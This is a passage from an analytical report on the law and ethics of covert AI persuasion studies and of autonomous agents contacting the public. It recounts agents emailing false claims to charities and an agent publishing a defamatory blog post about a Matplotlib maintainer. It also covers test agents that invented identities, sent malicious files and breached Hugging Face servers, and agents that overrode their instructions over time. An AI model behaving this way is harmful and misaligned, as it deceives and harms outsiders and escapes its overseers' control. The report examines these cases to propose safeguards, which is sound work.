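A critic of the Berlin study could point to the words "specifically developed" and object that the language model's maker developed it for everyone, not for this study. The team could answer that the Act distinguishes models from systems, and that it built its system, the software that picks posts, profiles people and publishes replies, purely for research. This argument works for an elaborate pipeline like the Zurich researchers', but less well for someone who pastes ChatGPT's replies into a forum. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exclusions.

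The words "sole purpose" are a bigger problem for companies, because an AI company that ran the same study partly to improve its product would lose the exclusion. Even a team that qualifies is exempt only from the AI Act and still has to follow data protection law and the ethical standards of its field.

### What the team must disclose if the exclusion fails

Article 50 of the Act requires AI content to be disclosed and labelled, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes it as largely untouched by the Digital Omnibus, which delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. The omnibus did give generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but that period has ended.

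The "provider" of an AI system, roughly whoever develops it, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time of their first interaction, unless this is obvious. The Commission's examples of such systems include AI bots on social networks. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, notes that a single exchange between a bot and a person is enough for this duty to apply. The provider must also give generated text, images, audio and video a mark that software can detect. Readers needn't be able to see the mark, but a forum that checked for marks could discover the experiment.

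Whoever uses the system (the "deployer") must label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts communicating opinions as informing the public, and politics as a matter of public interest, so a public reply about rent control would probably need a label. The team could argue that it was addressing only the person it replied to, but anyone can read the reply.

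Deployers don't have to label text if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include at least fact-checking, and the Commission expects the responsible person's or organisation's contact details to be easy to find. A covert account can hardly meet that condition, because publishing the laboratory's contact details would reveal the experiment.

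Human review may still exempt the team from the provider's duty to disclose. The Commission doesn't require disclosure of AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent as the main participants in a conversation, though it isn't enough that a person could have stepped in. If a researcher read and sent every reply, the team could argue that the poster was dealing with a person who used a writing tool. This is an unfortunate gap, because the poster would be just as deceived. As a deployer, the team would still have to label the reply.

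Article 50 also creates a problem for audits because it requires deployers to label deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made images, audio or video resembling existing people, places, objects or events. A news outlet in the EU that repeated Indicator's test of platform labels would have to label some of its own uploads, which would ruin the test. The outlet could claim the research exclusion, but it is unclear whether a journalist's audit counts as scientific research.

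Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a forum member, may complain to the authorities. The Reddit experiment ended 17 months before Article 50 began to apply.

### Is a university team a provider or a deployer?

The university would be the deployer, because its team decides whether and how to use the system, and the European Commission doesn't treat employees who work under an organisation's control as separate deployers. A researcher who had left the university before the study would probably be a deployer in their own right. The University of Zurich says its lead researcher had left before the study.

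Lawyers could argue either way about whether the team is also a provider. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". Putting a system into service includes using it oneself. The Commission counts as a provider an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use, or one that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The Zurich researchers did something similar by further training GPT-4o on the forum's successful comments. A team that only types requests into a commercial chatbot is probably just a deployer, because it is using somebody else's system. The Berlin team falls between these cases because it wrote a lot of software around a model it didn't change.

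Read literally, the requirement that a provider put the system into service under its own name excludes the team, because its account uses an invented name. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would reward the team for hiding its identity. No ruling on this has come to light.

If the team isn't a provider, it has only a deployer's duties. The duty to design for disclosure then falls on the company that supplied the AI, which can't see what happens on the forum. A hobbyist wouldn't have even a deployer's duties, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Yannic Kilcher, who used GPT-4chan to post on 4chan, might not qualify for this exemption if he regularly earned money from his YouTube channel.

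### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, when the Zurich accounts were still posting. According to the European Commission, the ban covers marketing or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

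An invented human persona is plainly deceptive. The Commission also gives persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of manipulation, if they lead to significant harm. Few political replies would meet that condition, because changing someone's mind about an issue like rent control isn't a significant harm, even when an AI does it.

An AI posing as a trauma counsellor is more dangerous. If it persuaded an abuse survivor to stop treatment, that could well be significant harm, especially as the Commission takes people's vulnerability into account. However, the harm must come from what the deception leads people to do, so distress that a user felt only on learning the truth would probably fall outside the ban.

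Violations of Article 5 carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5 also bans AI that uses biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race or political opinions. Forum posts aren't biometric data, so the team's profiling doesn't break that rule.

### When the Act requires consent

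The EU AI Act requires informed consent for tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a testing scheme that an authority supervises. *Article 60* allows providers and prospective providers to run these tests, but they must follow a written plan. Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, requires them to explain the test to their subjects and obtain freely given consent before it starts, so the test can't be covert.

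High-risk systems include AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. A company testing a canvassing bot on Berlin voters under Article 60 would therefore need their consent first. Most duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so it is unclear how much this requirement will restrain companies before then. Articles 60 and 61 wouldn't apply to the Berlin team's study if the research exclusion covers it, or if the team's replies aren't intended to affect votes.

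The Digital Omnibus extended this kind of testing to high-risk AI in more regulated products. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make the extension subject to "sufficient safeguards".

### Guessing politics and ethnicity from posts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or location. Using a language model to guess someone's politics from their posts fits this definition.

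Data posted under a pseudonym is still personal if someone could reasonably use it to identify the poster, and a long posting history often reveals a person's town, job and age. The team's profiling makes identification easier by gathering these details in one place.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that this includes information, such as a partner's name, from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. A post about a family recipe isn't normally sensitive, but it becomes so when a model uses it to infer ethnicity. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so it covers wrong guesses too.

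One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The team can rely on it when a poster has written that she votes Green, but not when the model has inferred a poster's ethnicity from his slang, because he never published that information.

Another exception covers scientific research, but only under EU or national law and with suitable safeguards. Germany's federal data protection act allows researchers to process sensitive data without consent if this is necessary for the research and the researchers' interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. State universities mostly follow similar state laws. The Berlin team would have to show that it needed the profiles, which is harder because the Zurich experiment's personalised replies did barely better than generic ones.

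The GDPR applies to research that uses personal data, but relaxes some rules for it. Researchers may keep data for longer and reuse data that others collected for a different purpose. They may refuse to delete someone's data if deletion would seriously impair the research. If they didn't get the data directly from the people it describes, they need not notify each person when doing so would seriously impair the study, as long as they protect those people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. They still need a legal basis for using the data, and must assess the risks beforehand if they profile sensitive traits on a large scale.

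These exemptions could cover reading a poster's history, but they are harder to apply to the conversation. Article 13, probably the strongest legal objection to the study, requires researchers who collect data directly from people to identify themselves and explain what the data is for at the time of collection. European data protection authorities treat observing someone as collecting data directly from them, so the notice would be due when the poster answered the AI, if not earlier. The team could reply that it collects everything from the forum's public pages, but this is a strained description of answers to its own account. The version of Article 13 adopted in 2016 makes no exception for research, though the Commission proposed adding one in November 2025, in a separate package of changes to data law.

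Swiss law is similar to the GDPR. The federal data protection act, revised in 2023, treats political views and ethnicity as sensitive and defines profiling in almost the same way. Private researchers may process such data without consent if they anonymise it as soon as possible and publish nothing that identifies anyone. But the act covers only private parties and federal bodies, and the University of Zurich is a cantonal institution under the canton's own law. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she first had to determine whether the university or individual researchers ran the Reddit experiment. If individuals ran it on their own account, the federal act would apply, and a different commissioner would be responsible.

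The GDPR may have covered the Reddit experiment too, since it applies to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people inside it. The Zurich researchers could not easily claim ignorance of where their subjects were, because their system guessed each person's location.

### California's bot law and its gaps

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

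The Berlin team isn't selling anything in its replies to people in Los Angeles, and a general argument about rent control isn't an attempt to influence a vote. The same argument might count as one during a campaign. Californians voted on Proposition 33, a rent control measure, in November 2024, and an AI account that argued against rent control that October would have been much closer to breaking the law.

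Even then, the team would have two defences. It could say that its arguments were honest and that it had deceived people only about who was making them. This wouldn't work if the AI claimed to be a landlord and cited its own tenants. If the team approved each reply by hand, it could also argue that it had no bot, because the law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or almost all "not the result of a person".

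The law is narrow partly because the US Constitution protects anonymous political speech. The Supreme Court confirmed that protection in 1995, when it struck down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an earlier and broader version of the California bill for similar reasons. Requiring every automated account to identify itself could also expose people who use software to post anonymously.

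Newer state laws mostly deal with businesses and their customers. Utah's 2024 law requires businesses to disclose that they use AI when a customer asks. Maine passed a law in 2025 against chatbots that mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. California and New York have disclosure rules for AI companions, and another California law requires large AI companies to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text. None of these laws seems to cover a university's noncommercial forum account.

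A company would also have to consider the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. An AI company would clearly violate the act if its bot posed as a satisfied customer. A bot that argued about rent control would be a harder case, because the deception has to matter to people's choices as consumers. In 2014 the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the commission about Facebook's emotion study, but the commission did not penalize Facebook for the study. The commission has no general power over public universities.

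### Does the team's location matter?

The table shows where each law would apply if a team in Los Angeles ran the same study, assuming the AI Act's research exclusion doesn't cover it.

| Team and poster | AI Act labelling duty | GDPR | California bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin team, Berlin poster | Probably applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Berlin team, Los Angeles poster | Probably applies | Applies | Only for sales or votes |
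| Los Angeles team, Berlin poster | Probably applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Los Angeles team, Los Angeles poster | Disputed | Doesn't apply | Only for sales or votes |

The GDPR covers whatever a Berlin university does with personal data, wherever the people concerned live. A platform user in Los Angeles therefore has more privacy rights against a research team in Berlin than against one at a Los Angeles university.

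The AI Act may apply to a study that takes place entirely in Los Angeles, because it covers deployers outside the EU if the AI's output is used inside it. The European Commission limits this to cases where the deployer foresees that use, but counts posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet as one of them. If the same reasoning applies to text, an American team might have to label a reply to someone in its own city because people in the EU can read the thread.

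## What changes when an AI agent acts on its own among the public?

The imaginary Berlin team could read every reply before its software posted it, and the Zurich researchers say they did. Even if nobody reads the drafts, researchers running a persuasion study settle most things in advance. Their software answers certain posts on one forum, usually once each. An agent works in a loop, sometimes for days, taking an action, receiving the result and picking the next action. Researchers give it a goal, but the agent chooses whom to contact, what to write and when.

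An ethics board that approves an autonomous agent's deployment approves a process without knowing what it will produce or who it will reach. Reading samples first helps less than it would for forum comments, because each step depends on earlier steps and on how strangers respond. In late 2025, several agents emailed games journalists about a puzzle the agents had built. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the agents were accurate at first but started making things up after five to ten emails, so a board that had read only the first five would have had little reason to worry.

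### AI Village and the thank-you emails

Those agents belonged to AI Village, a project that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent gets its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others, and Sage sets a new goal every one to four weeks. In a review of the year, AI Village's organisers argued that benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and can't show what agents do when a goal is vague or they get stuck. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to attend an event in a San Francisco park.

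One of the agents' goals was to run an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how their draft forms promised payment and confidentiality that the agents couldn't provide, and one mentioned a nonexistent ethics board. Sage's staff sent three messages to steer the agents away from this. The agents then recruited 39 people for an online survey, but forgot to include the condition they meant to test. They were acting as investigators, but only Sage's staff could have answered to a participant who felt misled.

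That autumn, the agents also tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had turned down the agents' benefits-screening tool. One agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" it, and in later emails the agents described the charity as using it around the world. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

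On 22 December Sage asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could that week, and to get confirmation that each recipient appreciated the act. They mostly sent thank-you emails. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary that may contain errors.

One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the software developer Willison (2025) traced it through AI Village's public logs. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address in the records of a software project. The email named AI Village and included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python,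 replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received.

Sage then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and not to comment or propose changes on GitHub, where programmers share code. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, told Willison that agents need email accounts if researchers want to see how they handle real tasks, such as running a shop. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents wrote to charities. Failing to act then was more serious than sending one unwelcome thank-you note, because Sage had published its account of the false claims in November.

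On the forum Hacker News, benatkin thought it absurd to object that a thank-you email affects people without their consent. Another commenter replied that it was spam, since nobody had decided to thank Pike. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* recalls that more than four decades ago Pike himself designed a program that posted generated text to an online singles group and fooled many readers. The email was less deceptive than that program because it disclosed that it came from an AI, but it was more intrusive because the agent had sought out Pike's address and written to him personally.

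One unwanted email is a trivial harm, but AI Village's agents now have far more time in which to contact people. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it now runs 27 agents for eight hours a day, which is 27 times as many agent-hours.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

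In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. The change addressed a task labelled "good first issue", meaning one suited to newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. He couldn't find out who ran the agent, and no AI company could simply switch it off, because it used OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines.

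The operator came forward anonymously later that month and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator's statement, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

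According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The operator apologised but denied requesting the attack or reading it before it was published. The operator's statement does not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

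Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned. In a follow-up, *Forensics and More Fallout*, he shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a human instruction along the way. Either way, Shambaugh had to spend hours defending his reputation, and about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

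### Trials in which people knew

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff who knew that an AI ran the shop. The agent's emails to wholesalers went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers. At one point the agent claimed that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. This was funny in an office of AI researchers, but it could have misled a member of the public.

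Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. According to Willison's posts tagged “ai-agents”, the café's agent ordered 120 eggs in its first week of stocking up. Customers can presumably learn that an AI is in charge, but a supplier who fills such an order may not know.

Organisers can more easily tell everyone about an agent when the community has a boundary. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month-long residential gathering in California whose organisers gave participants personal agents in June 2026. Consent can still be too narrow. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) studied agents in group chats. The company behind it had no ethics board, so its researchers followed published guidelines for internet research. They told people about the study and let them decline. They later recognised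 that agreeing to have an agent in a chat isn't the same as agreeing to let researchers analyse the chat, and asked for that permission separately.

### Tests that reached outsiders by accident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the task in ten runs and took 19 unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. It also sent deceptive messages and harmful files to other people.

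As in the Linux kernel study, a maintainer had to catch a malicious patch, but this time no researcher had planned to send one. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stresses that the conditions were unusual and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Still, nine of the ten runs with such behaviour involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model.

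OpenAI told The Guardian that the testing conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). OpenAI is right about the conditions, but the agent's messages went to ordinary users.

AISI's test was one of several in which AI agents acted outside the test environment. In an internal OpenAI test the same month, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

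Agents can also stray beyond their intended sites in careful academic studies. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers with university approval sent agents only to websites they had built and monitored them manually. In rare cases, agents still reached other people's sites, though they did no apparent damage. For *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), the researchers could not afford to build a private copy of the internet. After peer reviewers prompted them, they checked all of their agents' outgoing connections and found no unauthorised outreach.

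Ethics review can also miss the part of a study that affects outsiders. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the rules on collecting data from websites, reports that the Hebrew University's board approved the comparison with human participants. For the agents' requests to 1,895 live websites, it describes only the researchers' own precautions, such as a two-second gap between requests.

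The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who ran it | Who could stop it | Who was told | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Sage | Sage | Recipients, in the email itself | None known |
| Matplotlib attack | Anonymous operator | The operator; GitHub could block the account | Nobody beforehand | None known |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Both companies | Customers | None known |
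| AISI test | AISI | AISI | GitHub and affected users, afterwards | None known |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face could defend its servers | Nobody outside beforehand | None known |

In every case, somebody could have stopped the agent. The operator in the Matplotlib case didn't do so for six days. AISI took three days to notice a problem, then stopped its agents within an hour.

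### Which safeguards would have helped?

Every message an agent sends should carry a notice naming the organisation that runs it. Identifying only the AI can mislead people. The agent that emailed Pike signed with the model's name, so some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project. Naming the organisation would also have helped Shambaugh, who knew he was dealing with an AI but not whose it was. Disclosure barely reduces realism when researchers are studying what an agent can achieve openly, but it ruins a test of whether people mistake the agent for a human. The email system should add the notice automatically, because an agent that invents identities, as one did in AISI's test, can't be relied on to do it.

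Limits on the number of contacts have to cover the whole deployment. If Sage had let each of its ten agents write to five strangers a day, they could still have sent 250 emails in five days. That limit would not have stopped the email to Pike, which was only the third that Claude Opus 4.5 sent on Christmas Day.

An allowlist, which restricts an agent to approved recipients or websites, is much stricter. Project Vend effectively had one, and an allowlist would have spared Pike, the charities and the people AISI's agent contacted. But people who sign up to hear from an AI will probably answer emails that others would delete, so researchers can't learn from them how an agent fares with strangers. AI Village had a milder version of this problem, since its viewers were often the agents' audience and customers.

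If a list of approved websites includes GitHub, agents can post there as well as download tools, so the controls need to separate reading from posting. Blocking email alone isn't enough either, because agents may have other ways to reach people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents offer people money for tasks.

Requiring a human to approve an agent's first message to a stranger would probably have prevented the most harm for the least loss of information. Reading the 300 autumn emails at two minutes each would have taken ten hours, although checking their claims would have taken longer. Sage would still have had a record of everything the agents tried to send, and would have lost only the strangers' reactions. The approver would also need to check anything an agent publishes about a named person, since the attack on Shambaugh was a blog post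 rather than an email.

Approval makes agents less autonomous, though. After the December complaints, AI Village's agents built a form for requesting help, asked Binksmith to approve it, and spent the afternoon checking for a reply that never came. Approval also depends on the approver's judgement, as the Zurich experiment suggests.

Logs don't prevent harm, but they helped Willison and Shambaugh work out what had happened. Keeping logs doesn't make an experiment less realistic, but publishing them can spread personal information. Willison had to redact Pike's address when he quoted from AI Village's logs. It is also easy to name a person who will take complaints. With nobody named, the programmer Dan Abramov sent his complaint to an agent and asked it to tell the rest of the village, and Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the operator to come forward.

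With a stopping rule, researchers decide in advance what will end a deployment, such as one serious complaint or one false claim to a stranger. Such a rule would have halted AI Village's outreach in the autumn, before anyone wrote to Pike, and would have stopped the Matplotlib agent on the day of its attack. The rule works only if someone is watching the agent. AISI's agents were misbehaving from 25 July, but its staff noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alert went off. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run. Stopping early loses evidence about what an agent would do next, but researchers can often block its outside contacts and let it keep working.

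Sage put its ban on unsolicited email in the agents' instructions. Willison at first thought this was a poor solution, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open another email account. The agents obeyed, but the organisers' review found that some agents' habits had overridden explicit instructions over time. It is safer to use restrictions that an agent can't change, because it may ignore instructions.

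### Who is responsible for an agent's acts?

An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2026), who taught a reading group on autonomous vehicles at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to dogs and their wilder relatives. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is liable if they knew it was dangerous. By that standard, AI Village's false emails to charities warned Sage that its agents could do harm, and the attack on Shambaugh warned the operator of the agent responsible. Someone who keeps a wild animal is liable however careful they were, and a laboratory that gives a powerful agent open internet access with its safety filters off is closer to that position.

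Criminal law may help less. A reader of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so someone whose agent blackmails a stranger unprompted might not be guilty of it. It can also be unclear who controls an agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, found agents obeying people who weren't their owners and misrepresenting whose wishes they were carrying out. But the person who deployed the agent chose its tools and permissions and can usually shut it down, so it makes sense for that person to answer for it.

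People harmed by an agent first have to find the person responsible for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners that limits who may request a trace and records each request. It acknowledges that a skilled operator could evade tracing. For research deployments, a simpler option is for a funder or ethics board to require a named investigator before the agent starts.

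### Are these trials just ordinary product use?

Some people would say that agent trials need no research rules because agents are now ordinary products. In a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people, reported by Scientific American, 62% said their companies were at least experimenting with them. Nobody expects a sales team to consult an ethics board before its agent emails a potential customer, and an unwanted email wastes the same few seconds whether it comes from a company or a researcher. Research rules could also penalise groups like Sage, which publishes its logs and admits mistakes, while leaving alone companies that disclose less.

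One email does the same harm whether a business or an experimenter is behind it, but the two have different incentives. A business usually has a reason to stop when its agent angers people, because it loses customers. An experimenter can learn as much from an agent that angers people as from one that helps them. Shambaugh suspects that the Matplotlib operator left the agent running because the experiment had become too interesting to stop once the story had spread.

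Anyone whose agent can contact strangers could reasonably give a name, approve first contacts and shut the agent down after a serious complaint, whether or not they call it research. Requiring ethics review for every hobbyist's agent would be excessive, but review makes sense when people's reactions are part of what the investigator wants to learn. Sage's kindness goal would qualify, because the agents had to find out whether each recipient appreciated the gesture. AISI wanted to learn only about the models, so its test needed better containment more than ethics review.

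## Which study designs avoid covert exposure, and what do they give up?

Researchers who want to learn only about an AI system can often test it without exposing the public to it. To study how people respond to it, they can recruit volunteers or get permission from whoever runs the place where the study happens. Either choice makes the study less realistic, though sometimes only slightly.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate seven kinds of social media experiment on nine properties, including realism (which they call ecological validity) and control (how far researchers can decide what people see and who sees it). In the first six rows of the table, the realism and control entries follow their ratings. Their comparison doesn't cover the last four designs, so those entries are estimates on the same scale.

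| Design | Realism | Control | Consent | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert posts on a live platform | High | Low | None beforehand | Anyone with an account |
| Survey experiment | Low | High | Yes, though the purpose may be hidden | Most researchers |
| Platform built for research | Low to medium | High | Yes, though the purpose may be hidden | Teams with programmers and a budget |
| Simulation | Low | High | Not needed | Teams with computing power |
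| Altered feed for volunteers | Medium | Low | On installing the software | Teams with programmers |
| Open platform such as Bluesky | High | Medium | On joining | Teams with strong technical skills |
| Volunteers using a test chatbot for weeks | Medium | Medium | Yes, though the purpose may be hidden | Teams with programmers and a budget |
| Experiment led by a community | High | Medium | From moderators | Researchers whom moderators trust |
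| Test inside a willing institution | High | Medium | From organisers | Anyone the organisers accept |
| Offline test on archived posts | Low | High | From paid raters only | Anyone with the archive |

Among the older designs, the more realistic ones tend to be weaker on consent. Researchers have to recruit users for a mock platform, which gives them an obvious moment to ask for consent. They can skip both recruiting and asking on a live forum because it already has users.

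### Consented deception

In consented deception, people agree to join a study without learning everything about it until the end. Researchers can withhold quite a lot this way. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 volunteers argued aloud with a chatbot in virtual reality. The experimenter told them only halfway through that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size from the headset. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from a chatbot with a hidden incentive. The researchers then revealed the incentive, asked how morally wrong it was, and finally explained the whole study. Researchers could just as easily ask participants whether the study itself was wrong, and ethics boards could use the answers when reviewing the next team's application.

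Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people AI advisers, some of which secretly steered them towards a worse option. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a close friend. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the secretly biased advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used them still called them helpful. The scenarios were invented, and participants did not face the consequences of their choices.

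Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's study of a stealthy chatbot came much closer to everyday life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

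Eight weeks of covert exposure moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The people in the stealth group had presumably agreed to use a research chatbot and let the researchers measure their opinions, but they can't have known that it was meant to change their minds about the policy. This is a smaller deception than the one on r/ChangeMyView, because the researchers knew whom to debrief and nobody else read the chatbot's arguments. However, the design can't show how people respond when an AI joins a community they already belong to and passes for a member.

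### Do laboratory effects shrink in the field?

One open conversation shifted people's views on the policy more than ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that tried to persuade them covertly. The two groups differed in more than openness, so this gap doesn't show that laboratory effects shrink tenfold in real life. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when the policy came up. Someone who used it mostly for recipes may have encountered hardly any persuasion, so the average effect could be small even if the effect on the few who did discuss the policy was decent.

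Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still four times the stealth effect.

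Hackenburg and colleagues' AI out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers, and this result casts less doubt on their estimates than it seems to. An open conversation had a large effect here too, so the estimates are probably sound for people who sit through one. But a laboratory can't measure how many people would. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates these two steps, calling them "receive" and "accept". A laboratory pays people to receive the message and then measures whether they accept it.

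An AI conversation's total effect can be much smaller when few people agree to take part. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If a conversation moved each of those 73 by 21 percentage points, the average across all 8,000 would be about 0.2 points. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different studies, and people who volunteer for such a chat may be unusually easy or hard to persuade. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, and people see advertisements without agreeing to a conversation.

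A forum comment is also a weaker treatment than a chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversation 41% more persuasive than a single written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Tadepalli cites a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies, which found AI about as persuasive as people on average, with wide variation by model, topic and format. Researchers predicting the effects of AI comments on a forum should therefore start from experiments with single messages, which have drawn less attention because their effects are smaller.

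An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that informed consent and a prior briefing also make an experiment unlike a real campaign. They do, but researchers can measure how much a warning changes the results, and so far it isn't clear that it changes them much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who were told that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory still lowered their belief in it by 9.1 points on average. This drop was not detectably smaller than the drop among people who got no such warning, although the data are compatible with the warning reducing it by up to six points.

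Labelling an AI may make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model but some people were told that it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the finding may not carry over to politics or abuse. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching makes people harder to persuade. Perhaps learning how AI persuades people puts them on guard in a way that a label alone doesn't.

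Studies with informed consent can test how posing as a human affects an AI's persuasiveness. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for immigration, posing as a human in one condition and identifying itself as an AI in another. They measured opinions straight afterwards and again five weeks later. The Zurich researchers could not do this with deltas, which users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView award to comments that change their view. Consented studies can also measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought.

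### Changing what volunteers see

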